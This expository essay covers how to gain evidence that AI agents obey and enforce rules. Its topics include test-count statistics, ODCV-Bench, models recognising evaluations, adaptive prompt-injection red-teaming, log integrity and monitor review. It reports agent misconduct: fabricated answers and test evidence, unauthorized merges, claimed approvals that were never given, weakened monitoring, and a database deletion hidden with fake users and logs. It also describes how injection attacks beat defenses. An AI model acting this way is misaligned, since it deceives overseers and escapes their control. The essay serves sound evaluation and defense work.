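Claude Opus 4.7 got a perfect score on ODCV-Bench, with no violations in 80 runs. The runs came from 40 scenarios with two versions each, and Li, Fung and colleagues count 40 cases because the two versions share most of their content. The approximation, 3/40, gives an upper bound of 7.5%. They use a stricter convention, with a tail probability of 2.5% instead of 5%, and get 8.81%. A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore compatible with a violation in about one in eleven such scenarios.

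Supporting a claim of fewer than one violation per million actions takes about three million trials without a violation. If one violation occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million.

Small rates also add up. If a check misses each forbidden action with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ forbidden actions gets through is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

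The last column below gives this chance for 1,000 forbidden actions, assuming the true miss rate is the highest consistent with the clean trials.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the miss rate | Chance of at least one miss in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

A company that wants 95% confidence that the chance of any miss in 1,000 forbidden actions is below 1% needs about 300,000 clean trials.

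Both formulas assume that trials are independent, which is a strong assumption. An agent that meets a refusal may look for another route, as OpenAI's long-running model did, and its later attempts may be more likely to succeed than its first. Repeated runs of one task in the test set are also not separate pieces of evidence. Qin and colleagues compared two conditions on seven tasks with five runs each. The difference was not significant when they counted the seven tasks (p = 0.25), but it would have appeared significant if they had counted all 35 runs separately (p = 0.0006). Three million clean trials would therefore have to be three million different cases, rather than 40 scenarios run 75,000 times each.

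Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability of software such as aircraft controls, for which the target may be one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and confirming that at such low failure rates would take an infeasible amount of testing.

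Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, without other strong evidence about a system, a period without failure gives roughly even odds that the next period of the same length will also be free of failure. By this reasoning, a coding agent that has completed 10,000 actions without a violation has about a 50% chance of completing another 10,000 without one, which is much lower than most people would infer from its record.

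Advocates of testing have two replies. First, software allows far more trials than aircraft do. A gateway that compares addresses with a list can handle millions of test requests with little computing power. This argument is weaker for whole agents, because each ODCV-Bench run can take up to 50 steps and somebody has to devise the scenarios.

The other reply is to test the situations in which the agent could break the rule. Suppose only one in a thousand of the coding agent's actions gives it an occasion to send code outside. Then 3,000 clean trials on such occasions bound the violation rate at one per thousand occasions, or one per million actions. This reduces the number of trials needed a thousandfold. But the figure of one in a thousand has to come from records of real use, and the calculation assumes that the agent never sends code out on any other occasion.

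### Cases that do not resemble use

All of these bounds apply to cases like those in the test set. Suppose that real work contains several types of case, that type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of it, and that the agent breaks the rule at rate $r_i$ on that type. The violation rate in use is then

$$\sum_i w_i r_i$$

Testers can measure the rates $r_i$ for the types they include. The shares $w_i$ depend on the users' work. A type missing from the test set adds nothing to the score, however many violations it causes in practice.

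Two ODCV-Bench scenarios show how much a score can depend on this mix. In both, the agent analyzes experimental data, checks whether the results meet statistical thresholds and writes a report, either for a journal submission or for a grant renewal application. Across the models, the violation rate was 66.7% for the journal task and 4.5% for the grant task. For the same agents, the overall rate would be 35.6% on a test set with equal numbers of each task, but 10.7% on one with nine grant tasks for every journal task. Li, Fung and colleagues offer their benchmark for comparing models, versions and instructions, and say it does not estimate the rate of incidents in deployment.

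Missing types are harder to deal with than wrong proportions, because nobody knows what is missing. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) compared automatic methods of generating test cases by how many of 125 regulatory requirements the cases covered. Cases built around imagined users covered 33.1%. Cases built from a structured description of the industry and its regulations covered 48.3%, still less than half. The advantage of this second method over asking a language model for test cases was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

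They also describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank, in a trial alongside the bank's normal process. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty conversion rule dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. A test set of English names would not have exposed this fault, however large it was.

A simulated test did expose the gap, which encourages advocates of testing. Once testers know about a gap, they can add a case that covers it and rerun that case after every later change. They can also draw cases from logs of real work, so that the mix of cases is closer to the mix in actual use. Neither remedy helps much against an attacker who looks for cases the testers left out.

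### Models that recognize a test

A model may recognize a test even if the people who built it consider it realistic. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use, using 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers asked each model whether a record came from a test, using up to five questions chosen because they best brought out that model's ability. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1.

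The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three proprietary families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model in the study scored highest. OpenAI's models went from 0.78 to 0.83. Anthropic's went from 0.76 to 0.89, but Anthropic's newer model is also larger, so age may not be the main reason for its higher score.

The models showed this ability when asked. The study did not measure whether they think about tests unprompted or act differently when they do. If they do act differently, test results could be wrong in either direction, since a model might behave well because it expects to be examined or break a rule because it believes nothing real is at stake.

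When a model's answer doesn't mention a test, that is weak evidence that the model didn't recognize one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a pattern in the internal activity of each of six open models that separated test prompts from real users' prompts, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. When the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model took the prompt for a test. The pattern hardly predicted which answers would mention one. The two sets of prompts also differ in subject and style, so the pattern may partly reflect those differences rather than recognition of a test.

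Evaluators already treat this as a practical problem. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, the model with the perfect score on ODCV-Bench. Such remarks appeared in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one evaluation in that report. That evaluation was not ODCV-Bench, so the 9% does not show that the model recognized the ODCV-Bench scenarios, but the perfect score can't rule that out.

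A model's ability to recognize tests weakens evidence about enforcement much less than evidence about compliance, because a gateway that compares addresses with a list handles a test request like any other. A model on its best behavior may still propose nothing forbidden, which leaves the gateway's blocking untested. Testers can avoid this by sending forbidden requests directly to the gateway. For tests of compliance, the remedy is only partial. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues designed their software to measure how recognizable a benchmark is, so testers can find the most obvious cases and rework them.

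### Passing for the wrong reason

Even when an agent behaves the same in a test as it would in real use, the rule may have nothing to do with its good conduct. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows this, and *Governed Individuation* gives the details.

The researchers first collected cases in which a gate had refused an agent's actions. A model used these refusals to write a one-sentence principle about what to avoid, which the agent then received as guidance on new tasks. To test whether agents followed the rule or just became more cautious, the researchers paired forbidden actions with permitted ones that looked similar. For example, reading a secret used in production was forbidden, but reading a public configuration file was allowed. An agent that understood the rule would still read the file but not the secret.

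On Mistral-7B, a small open model, the principle cut violations from 86% to 11%. But it also made the agent refuse 26% of permitted actions, while a general cue to be careful made it refuse none. On two other small models, the principle and the general cue produced statistically indistinguishable results. The researchers had predicted that the principle would do better than the cue, and they reported that the prediction failed.

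GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, by contrast, committed no violations and refused no permitted actions, whether they had the principle, another cue or no cue. Qin and colleagues call the taught rule "causally inert" on these tasks. The models' existing habits were enough to explain their behavior.

A rule's effect is $v_0 - v_1$, where $v_0$ is the violation rate without the rule and $v_1$ is the rate with it. For GPT-5.5 both rates were zero, so the test showed no effect. A company that had tested the model only with the rule would have recorded a perfect score and might well have wrongly credited the rule. The rules tested in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* more than halved the violation rate, although the score with them was far worse than GPT-5.5's.

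The distinction matters to a company because it controls its rules but not a model's habits. A later version of the model may have different habits. If the company changes a rule, for instance by deciding that a certain contractor no longer counts as an insider, an agent that has been acting on habit will carry on as before.

Testers can apply the same comparison to a gateway. Suppose the coding agent completes 500 tasks in an isolated copy of the company's systems with the gateway on, and uploads nothing. If it also uploads nothing with the gateway off, the test provides no evidence about the gateway. If it uploads code 40 times with the gateway off, the gateway very probably prevented uploads in the first run. A log of blocked attempts can provide similar evidence from a single run.

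If a company claims only that its agent behaved well in the test, it can reasonably reply that the cause of that behavior doesn't matter as long as nobody's code leaks. That reply is not enough to support a claim that the system enforces its rules.

A better reply is that the tasks were too easy. Two models already scored zero, so a rule could not improve their results, and the experiment cannot show that rules would have no effect on harder tasks. Some evidence suggests that content can matter. In a separate set of fourteen software decisions, the principle reduced Mistral's violations from 14% to zero, while a version built from refusals with mismatched reasons left them at 14%. This result is suggestive at best because the set was so small.

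Test designers can therefore include rules that no model would follow out of habit. For example, the company could forbid the coding agent to use a popular, harmless software library, and give it tasks for which most programmers would choose that library. Without the rule, the agent should use the library often. If it stops using the library when the rule is in the prompt, the instruction has changed its behavior. If it keeps trying to install the library and the gateway blocks every attempt, the company has evidence of enforcement.

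## The view that only attack shows whether rules hold

A tester who writes five hundred cases for the coding agent chooses them all in advance. An attacker can see how the gateway handles the first attempt before choosing the second, and only one attempt has to succeed. Security testers therefore give little weight to a good score on a fixed set. Its cases cover failures that somebody already knew about, and the developer may have fixed exactly those.

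Fixed test sets can also have large gaps. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. An agent could pass every benchmark in the review and still let an outsider gradually corrupt its long-term memory.

### Static and adaptive evaluation

In a static evaluation, the tester runs a fixed list of attacks and counts the successes. For the coding agent, this might mean replaying five hundred recorded upload attempts. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester knows how the defense works, has a stated budget of time or attempts, and changes approach after each failure. This tester would start by reading the gateway's code and rule list, then spend the second day on whatever came closest to working on the first. The tester gets knowledge of the defense because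 a defense that depends on a secret design fails once the design leaks, and its owner may never learn of the leak.

The choice of attack method can reverse a result. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defenses. Some aim to stop users from extracting harmful content from a model, and others to stop an agent from obeying instructions that a third party has planted in the material it reads. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. With attacks adapted to each defense, the researchers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defenses that add wording to the prompt, fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third, which trains the model to resist planted instructions, the success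 rate rose from 2% to 96%.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. In the scenarios where they compared the two approaches, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. So in 2025, an automated tester's failure to break a system was weak evidence that the system's rules held, even if the tester adapted its attacks.

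The twelve defenses use prompts, extra training, trained detectors or hidden test signals. None is a fixed check on where a file may go, so these results don't show that a reference monitor would also fail. They do weaken a company's enforcement claim if it puts a trained detector at its enforcement point and cites the detector's score on a public test set as evidence.

### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition on the platform of Gray Swan AI, a security company, with the UK AI Security Institute among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 people tried to make agents running on 22 models break their policies in 44 simulated deployments. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. An automated judge assessed the attempts first, and participants could appeal its decisions to human experts. Every model committed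 every violation that the organizers had set as a target.

Those totals give a success rate of 3.4% per attempt, but the paper reports 12.7% overall because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. Anyone who quotes a rate from such an exercise should state the denominator. Attacks through third-party material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks through direct conversation.

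The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single attack per target produced 20% to 60% of the violations, depending on the model, and ten attacks produced nearly all of them for most models. These rates are high partly because the organizers had picked attacks that already worked on some model.

In the paper's sample agents, the rules are sentences in the prompt. One agent is a medical clerk with a tool that looks up patients by ID number and an instruction to look up only the current user. A wrapper around the tool could refuse any lookup where the ID isn't the current user's, but the agent has none. For agents like this one, the competition measured whether they followed their prompts under attack. Its results are strong evidence against a company's claim to enforce rules through prompts alone, but much weaker evidence about a system with an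 enforcement point such as that wrapper.

A second competition also required, in all but a few scenarios, that a successful attack leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants did not appear to be running out of ideas.

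The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026, and a separate three-week bounty that targets agent programs in production. The bounty tests enforcement more directly, because participants also attack the program around the model.

### Stronger models and stronger testers

Old attacks have stopped working on some of the newest models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, replayed human attacks from the second competition against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and found that none succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error. They also trained an automated tester, GPT-Red, by having it attack a varied group of models that were learning to resist its attacks. In a new exercise based on the same competition, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%.

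Google DeepMind's newest results are less reassuring. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used groups of cooperating AI agents as testers. In each of 100 scenarios, the testers had up to 320 attempts to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's task. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt.

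| Model under attack | Tester: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | Tester: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Tester: Gemini 4 Argon, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon scored 100% in the first column, but it failed in a third of the same scenarios with a stronger tester and more attempts. A developer who had run only the weaker test could have published the 100% score in good faith.

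These failure rates probably overstate the danger to users. The target actions were mostly harmless, and a model might resist harmful ones more firmly. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. They left those protections on in a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash, which used a different tester model and different scenarios. The tester model succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

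Since 2025, the best models have become able to withstand attacks that used to work, but some capable open models hardly resist at all. Models still look safer when tested with fixed attacks than with adaptive ones.

### How a 1% chance grows

The formula for accumulated misses also applies to an attacker's attempts. The table shows the chance of at least one success if each attempt to get code past the agent's defenses has a 1% chance of succeeding. The last column shows the effect of a defense that is ten times better.

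| Attempts | 1% per attempt | 0.1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |

A defense that stops 99% of attempts will almost certainly fail against someone who can try a thousand times. Cutting its failure rate from 1% to 0.1% only means that the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's prediction can be far off. In the second competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. With a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 80% of the scenarios. Attacks actually succeeded in 13 scenarios, or 35%. Some scenarios were probably much easier than others, and some attempts probably repeated ideas that had already failed. Attackers who learn from each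 failure would instead raise the percentage. A report should therefore give the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, along with the success rate per attempt.

The calculation also assumes that nobody interrupts the attacker. If the gateway alerts a person after ten refusals and that person cuts off the source, the attacker gets ten chances instead of a thousand. But only the attempts that the model goes along with reach the gateway. If the model ignores the first 990, the gateway sends no alert while the attacker is learning.

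### When a failed attack is good evidence

A failed attack supports a claim of enforcement only if the same team would probably have broken a weaker system. The company can check this by planting a known flaw in one copy of the gateway and seeing whether the team finds it. Passing this check doesn't prove the team is good enough. In DeepMind's study, Gemini 3.6 Flash broke its own model in 83 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts, so it was a competent tester by that standard, but it found nothing in Gemini 4 Argon.

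Automated testers can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that models with safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks. If nobody reads the logs, a run full of refusals looks like evidence that the defense works.

A tester's access to a system matters as much as the tester's skill. One of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues retested failed 76% of the time against a tester who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who knew how it worked. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, but a tester that could query GPT-5 directly succeeded on 30% of the tasks within four attempts. If a company denies its testers access, their failures may reflect that restriction rather than the strength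 of the company's defenses.

The parties should set a stopping rule in advance, along with the budget. In DeepMind's study, the search in each scenario ended when one agent succeeded, when every agent had used its 20 attempts, or when the run reached an overall limit. Without such a rule, a company could end a test before any attack succeeded, or commission five tests and publish the best one. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could fail at all. A company also needs to know how much effort a break takes, since a gateway that takes an expert team a month to defeat may be adequate for ordinary code but not for the keys to a payment system.

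Some attacks must stay hidden from the developer, who might otherwise fix only the cases in the test. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held back one dataset from each field and the entire field of agentic coding. The model's resistance on this material ranged from just over 50% to 89%, well below its perfect result on the old human attacks. OpenAI controlled the attacker, the defender and the choice of what to hold back, so an outside team with its own attacks would provide stronger evidence.

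After a repair, testers need to search for attacks again from the start, because replaying the successful attack shows only that the repair stops that attack. They should also include ordinary tasks in the retest to check whether the repair has raised the false-alarm rate.

### Attacks that the authors wrote themselves

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) presents a gate that applies fixed rules to each proposed action, requires specified documents as evidence, and sends unfamiliar actions to a person. In the paper's tests on 60,000 synthetic cases, some with adversarial evidence, the gate allowed no forbidden action and no attack succeeded.

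Few enforcement designs have passed so many cases, and a gate with fixed rules ought to do well. But the same researchers designed the gate, the types of attack and the answer key. The evaluation used hostile inputs but was static, because no case changed in response to the gate's decisions. The 3/n bound would apply only to further cases from the same generator. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also assume that the identity service, the policy store and the cryptographic keys are secure. That is reasonable for a test of decision logic, but a real attacker might attack those first.

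The gate scored 98.9% on its developers' large benchmark. Two people then independently labeled 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulations, without seeing any system's answers, and agreed on all of them. On these cases, the fixed-rule systems were more cautious than the two people, which the benchmark had not revealed, and a language model came closer to their judgments. This result concerns false alarms, not attacks, but it shows why testers want outsiders, such as the Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs teams that tested Claude Code, to choose the cases.

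### Attacks on the agent's own rules

Automated probing now also tests the claim that an agent cannot gain authority. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates attacks and the files and web pages needed to run them. It targets personal assistants that keep their instructions, memories and skills in files and reload them in later sessions. Overriding privileges is one of the nine kinds of harm it covers.

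Some cases test whether outside material can lead the agent to change its own files. Others start with a file that somebody has already altered and test whether a harmful action follows. After each run, the program inspects the files and application records. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be to compare the permission file before and after the attack and look for lines that nobody approved.

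The researchers ran 330 of these cases on seven agent programs with four models. More than half of the attacks succeeded in most combinations of program and model, and the more resistant combinations lost much of their usefulness. Because the two kinds of case are separate, the results don't show how likely an attack is to succeed from beginning to end. Li, Hu and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks soon go out of date, which must also be true of their 330 cases. The generator may last longer, since it produces a successful attack for less than ten cents.

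### Objections and replies

A team's failure to break a system does not prove that nobody can. Nasr and colleagues accept this and say an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Advocates of probing reply that, by Herley's argument, no other observation could prove a system unbreakable either. People who favor design evidence can answer that a proof covers every case within its assumptions, while a team with two weeks can test very few. The two approaches work best together when testers attack those assumptions. If a proof assumes that code can leave only through the gateway, the outside team should spend its time looking for another way out.

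Another objection is that the success of attacks in a laboratory does not establish how often they succeed in real use. Participants in the second competition could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that few real attackers have. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in deployment. Advocates can correctly reply that one genuine break refutes a claim of "never", whatever the rate. But a company deciding whether to keep using an agent also needs to know how often such attacks occur and how often they succeed against its own setup, which a competition can't measure.

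Test results also go out of date. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 87% when a newer tester attacked it, although the model had not changed. Recurring competitions and cheap automated testers are the obvious remedy, but they still leave gaps. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has missed.

Finally, an agent can break a rule when nobody is attacking it, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it posted its results publicly. Advocates answer that if a determined opponent cannot get code out, an honest mistake is unlikely to. This is convincing when the opponent may try every route, but less so for tests such as the second competition, in which the attacker could alter only one piece of the material the agent read. An agent that misunderstands its task can go wrong at any step, including many the attacker was not allowed to touch.

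## The view that the record of real use decides

A competition can show that somebody can get code out of an agent. A company that already uses an agent also wants to know whether code has left through it, and only records of that use can show this. Some people therefore give these records more weight than any test. Real use includes the tasks people set, the tool configurations they use, and mistakes that nobody would think to put in a test.

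Testers also need the record of real use to choose a realistic mix of cases, whether or not they consider it the best evidence. The record also reduces the problem of models that recognize tests. A model may suspect a test during real work, but its behavior is still what the company's claim is about.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study on the forum LessWrong, describes a session that few testers would have invented. A developer was using a planning workflow in which the agent asks questions and saves the answers in a file that other agents treat as settled. The question tool was broken and returned all 16 questions marked as answered but with no answers in them. The agent made up an answer to each one, wrote the file and committed it to the project. The developer then asked where the answers had come from.

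The study covers 8,600 sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset and the researchers' own work. A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session for two kinds of conduct. "Overselling" means giving the user a false picture of how complete or well checked the work is. "Monitor evasion" means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. Across the study, some agents merged code into the main branch without authorization, and others claimed approvals that review agents had never given. The researchers took particular care to avoid false findings of severe conduct, which makes missed cases more likely.

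Anthropic also recommends more monitoring of agents after release, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The company opposes requiring people to approve every action, because that adds friction without necessarily making agents safer.

### Four conditions on a record

A log is evidence for a claim of enforcement only if it is complete and unaltered, it contains enough information to show whether the system enforced its rules, and someone reviews it in a way that would reveal violations.

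Ordinary logs are rarely complete. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that a program writes log entries where its developer chose to put them, usually to help with debugging. In Tallam's design, the component that decides on an action also records the decision, and each control that carries it out adds a signed note of what it did. Every record also identifies the related ones. An auditor can then tell a missing record from a moment when the agent did nothing, and must allow for anything that could have happened where a record is missing.

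Anthropic found that from May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier meant to catch biological risks never ran on about 133 million conversations the company collected from some 50,000 contractors for feedback. A setting for internal testing had switched off both the classifier's blocking and its logging, so the lack of warnings was not evidence that the conversations were safe. Anthropic had kept the conversations and later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search them. People then checked 62 that it had flagged as high-risk, excluding those from deliberate attack exercises, and found no misuse that gave an attacker usable help.

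Even a complete log may lack the facts needed to answer a question. Suppose an entry records that the coding agent sent a file at 14:02 and that the gateway allowed it. Whether company code left the company depends on what was in the file and who controls the destination address. Janssen (2026) generalizes this in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. To settle a yes-or-no question about particular events, a record must classify them in the terms of the question (this file is company code, that address is outside) and contain the relation the question depends on, such as whether the file was derived from a confidential one or whether the agent's permission was valid at that moment. A log that satisfies a legal duty to record events can still lack both.

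Janssen presents these conditions as necessary but accepts that a record can meet them and still be incomplete or false. The argument follows from the definitions. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three expert panels would try to answer the same questions from records that vary in detail, but has not yet reported results.

It is hard to check whether a past action was authorized if the rules have changed since. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each action that identifies the exact versions of the policy and the delegation behind the decision. If somebody edits the coding agent's permission file on Tuesday, the receipt for an upload on Monday still points to Monday's version, and an outsider can rerun the decision. The scheme assumes that nobody has stolen the signing keys and that entries can be added to the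 log but never removed.

Review is the condition that depends most on people. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement at AI companies. A separate monitor model reads transcripts of agents' actions and flags suspicious ones, and human reviewers then judge whether the activity is a concern. False alarms can make reviewers less reliable. Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of which break a rule, and the monitor flags 80% of the violations and 1% of everything else. Reviewers then receive 80 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. Roughly one flag in 126 is real, and a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred in a row may well dismiss the next one too.

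### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and with a good function nobody can practically find a different text that gives it too. With $H$ for the hash function and $x_i$ for the content of entry $i$, a chained log like that of Ng and colleagues gives the entry this code:

$$h_i = H(x_i, h_{i-1})$$

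Suppose the coding agent's log has four entries, which record that the agent read a ticket, edited a file, uploaded the file to an outside address, and ran the tests. Someone later rewrites entry 3 to show that the upload went to the company's own server.

1. An auditor recomputes the code of entry 3 from the altered text. The result does not match the stored $h_3$.
2. To hide this, the forger replaces $h_3$ with the new code. Entry 4 now fails the check, because the log computed $h_4$ from the old $h_3$.
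3. The forger recomputes $h_4$ and would do the same for any later entries. The chain is now consistent from beginning to end.
4. The auditor compares the final code with a copy that somebody else saved before the change. The two differ, so the auditor knows that the log has changed.

The same check exposes deleted or reordered entries. But it needs a copy of the latest code stored where the forger cannot reach it. If a company sends that code to an outside auditor every hour, a forger could still rewrite up to an hour of recent entries. Tallam's design also signs each record, so a forger would need the signing key.

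None of this shows that the agent's program logged everything. If the agent runs a script that opens its own connection, and the program records only its built-in tools, the log has no entry for the upload. The chain still passes every check because nobody altered an entry. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the omission, because the log assigns a number only when it writes an entry. A chain also preserves an entry whether it is true or false. If the agent in the planning session had written its invented decisions to such a log, the codes would have protected them from later correction.

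To find missing entries, the company has to compare the agent's log with records kept by other systems, such as the network gateway's list of connections or the code-hosting service's list of changes. If the gateway lists a connection that the agent's log doesn't, the log is incomplete. The comparison can't detect an action that is missing from both the log and the other records.

### Records that exist but do not answer the question

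A signed log does not always give a company all the evidence it needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested simple methods that assume it does. The benchmark has 64 constructed cases covering eight kinds of record, including reasoning traces, signed chains of delegation and tool-call firewall logs. Each kind appears in one complete case and seven damaged ones, where, for example, the approval behind an action is missing or the records disagree about who acted. Each method must decide whether the records are enough to answer a question about one decision.

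| Method for accepting a case | Cases accepted, of 64 | Wrongly accepted, as a share of all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 75% |
| A record has a valid format | 56 | 75% |
| A signed or hash-chained entry exists | 40 | 50% |
| Four standard types of document all exist | 8 | 0% |
| The record passes a check made for its type | 8 | 0% |
| Solozobov's own scorer | 8 | 0% |

The third method accepted all eight cases that lacked evidence of who had authorized the action. For the coding agent, this would be like accepting a signed entry for a change to the main branch without checking for the reviewer's approval.

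Solozobov's scorer never accepted an insufficient record, but the paper acknowledges that a method that rejected every case would do the same. The scorer also had to judge eight properties of each case, such as who acted and under which policy, and its accuracy averaged only 56.25%. It did worst, at 25%, on the property that a claim of enforcement depends on most, which is what the agent had asked to do and what the system had allowed, blocked or carried out.

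The benchmark is synthetic, and its one author wrote the rules that determine the labels. The 50% and 75% figures also depend on the decision to make 56 of the 64 cases insufficient, so they do not estimate how often real auditors go wrong. The benchmark does show that a record can exist, be validly formatted and be signed without containing the answer.

### Evidence that agents supply about themselves

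Agents sometimes supply the records used to judge their own work. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a software project in which agents from three model families produced a 100,000-line system. A checking program accepted a change only if it satisfied the project's formal requirements. One agent submitted evidence that features it had never tested had passed, and named "governance-audit" as the source.

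The repair has three parts. The checking program now accepts evidence only from a fixed list of sources, such as its own test gate or a human reviewer. The server computes a hash of the test files, so the agent cannot supply its own. A single operation runs the tests, computes the hash and submits the result, which ties the evidence to a run. The hash alone would show which tests existed but not whether anyone had run them.

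Gorinevski counts 78 incidents of invented evidence but does not give the total number of submissions, so the rate is unknown. All the reported experience comes from one organization. The repair relies on the checking program and the test runner being sound, and it cannot detect a poor test. An agent that wrote an empty test could get a genuine record of a pass.

Ng and colleagues collected 31 public cases from across the industry, plus one disputed case, in which an AI system claimed its work was correct or complete and the facts contradicted it. In 13 of the 32, the system had made something up. In eight the work was broken, in five it had harmful side effects, and in four it was only partly done. In the other two, the system had gamed the measure of success.

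For each case, Ng and colleagues identified the least evidence that would have exposed the false report. Looking up a citation would have been enough in eight cases, capturing a log in eight and running tests in seven. The rest needed a person's approval, a check on the state of an outside system or, in one case, a screenshot. In one of the worst cases, a coding agent deleted a database while changes were forbidden, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. Checking the evidence could have stopped anyone from accepting the agent's report, but it would have come too late to prevent the deletion.

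Many products already collect what such checks need. Of the 12 agent systems that Ng and colleagues examined, 11 capture the output of tools and nine capture changes to files. Only two, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and the benchmark OSWorld, document a rule that the system accepts work only if it comes with evidence. The researchers chose the 32 incidents from public reports, which favor dramatic failures, so the incidents can't show how common false reports are.

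### How much silence proves

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each action, and reviewers catch a share $r$ of the violations. An action then leads to a justified alarm with probability $pr$. If the actions are independent, the chance of $N$ actions without such an alarm is $(1-pr)^N$. Setting this to 5%, as in the calculation for clean tests, gives the 95% upper bound on the violation rate:

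$$(1-pr)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N \times r}$$

The table applies this to 30,000 actions without an alarm. The last column multiplies the bound by the number of actions to give the expected number of violations at that rate.

| Share of violations caught ($r$) | Upper bound on the violation rate | Expected violations in the 30,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 in 8,000 | about 4 |
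| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 |
| 0.002 | 1 in 20 | 1,500 |

The last column is $3/r$, whatever the number of actions. A longer period with no detected violations lowers the bound on the violation rate, but only better review lowers the number of violations that may already have happened unnoticed.

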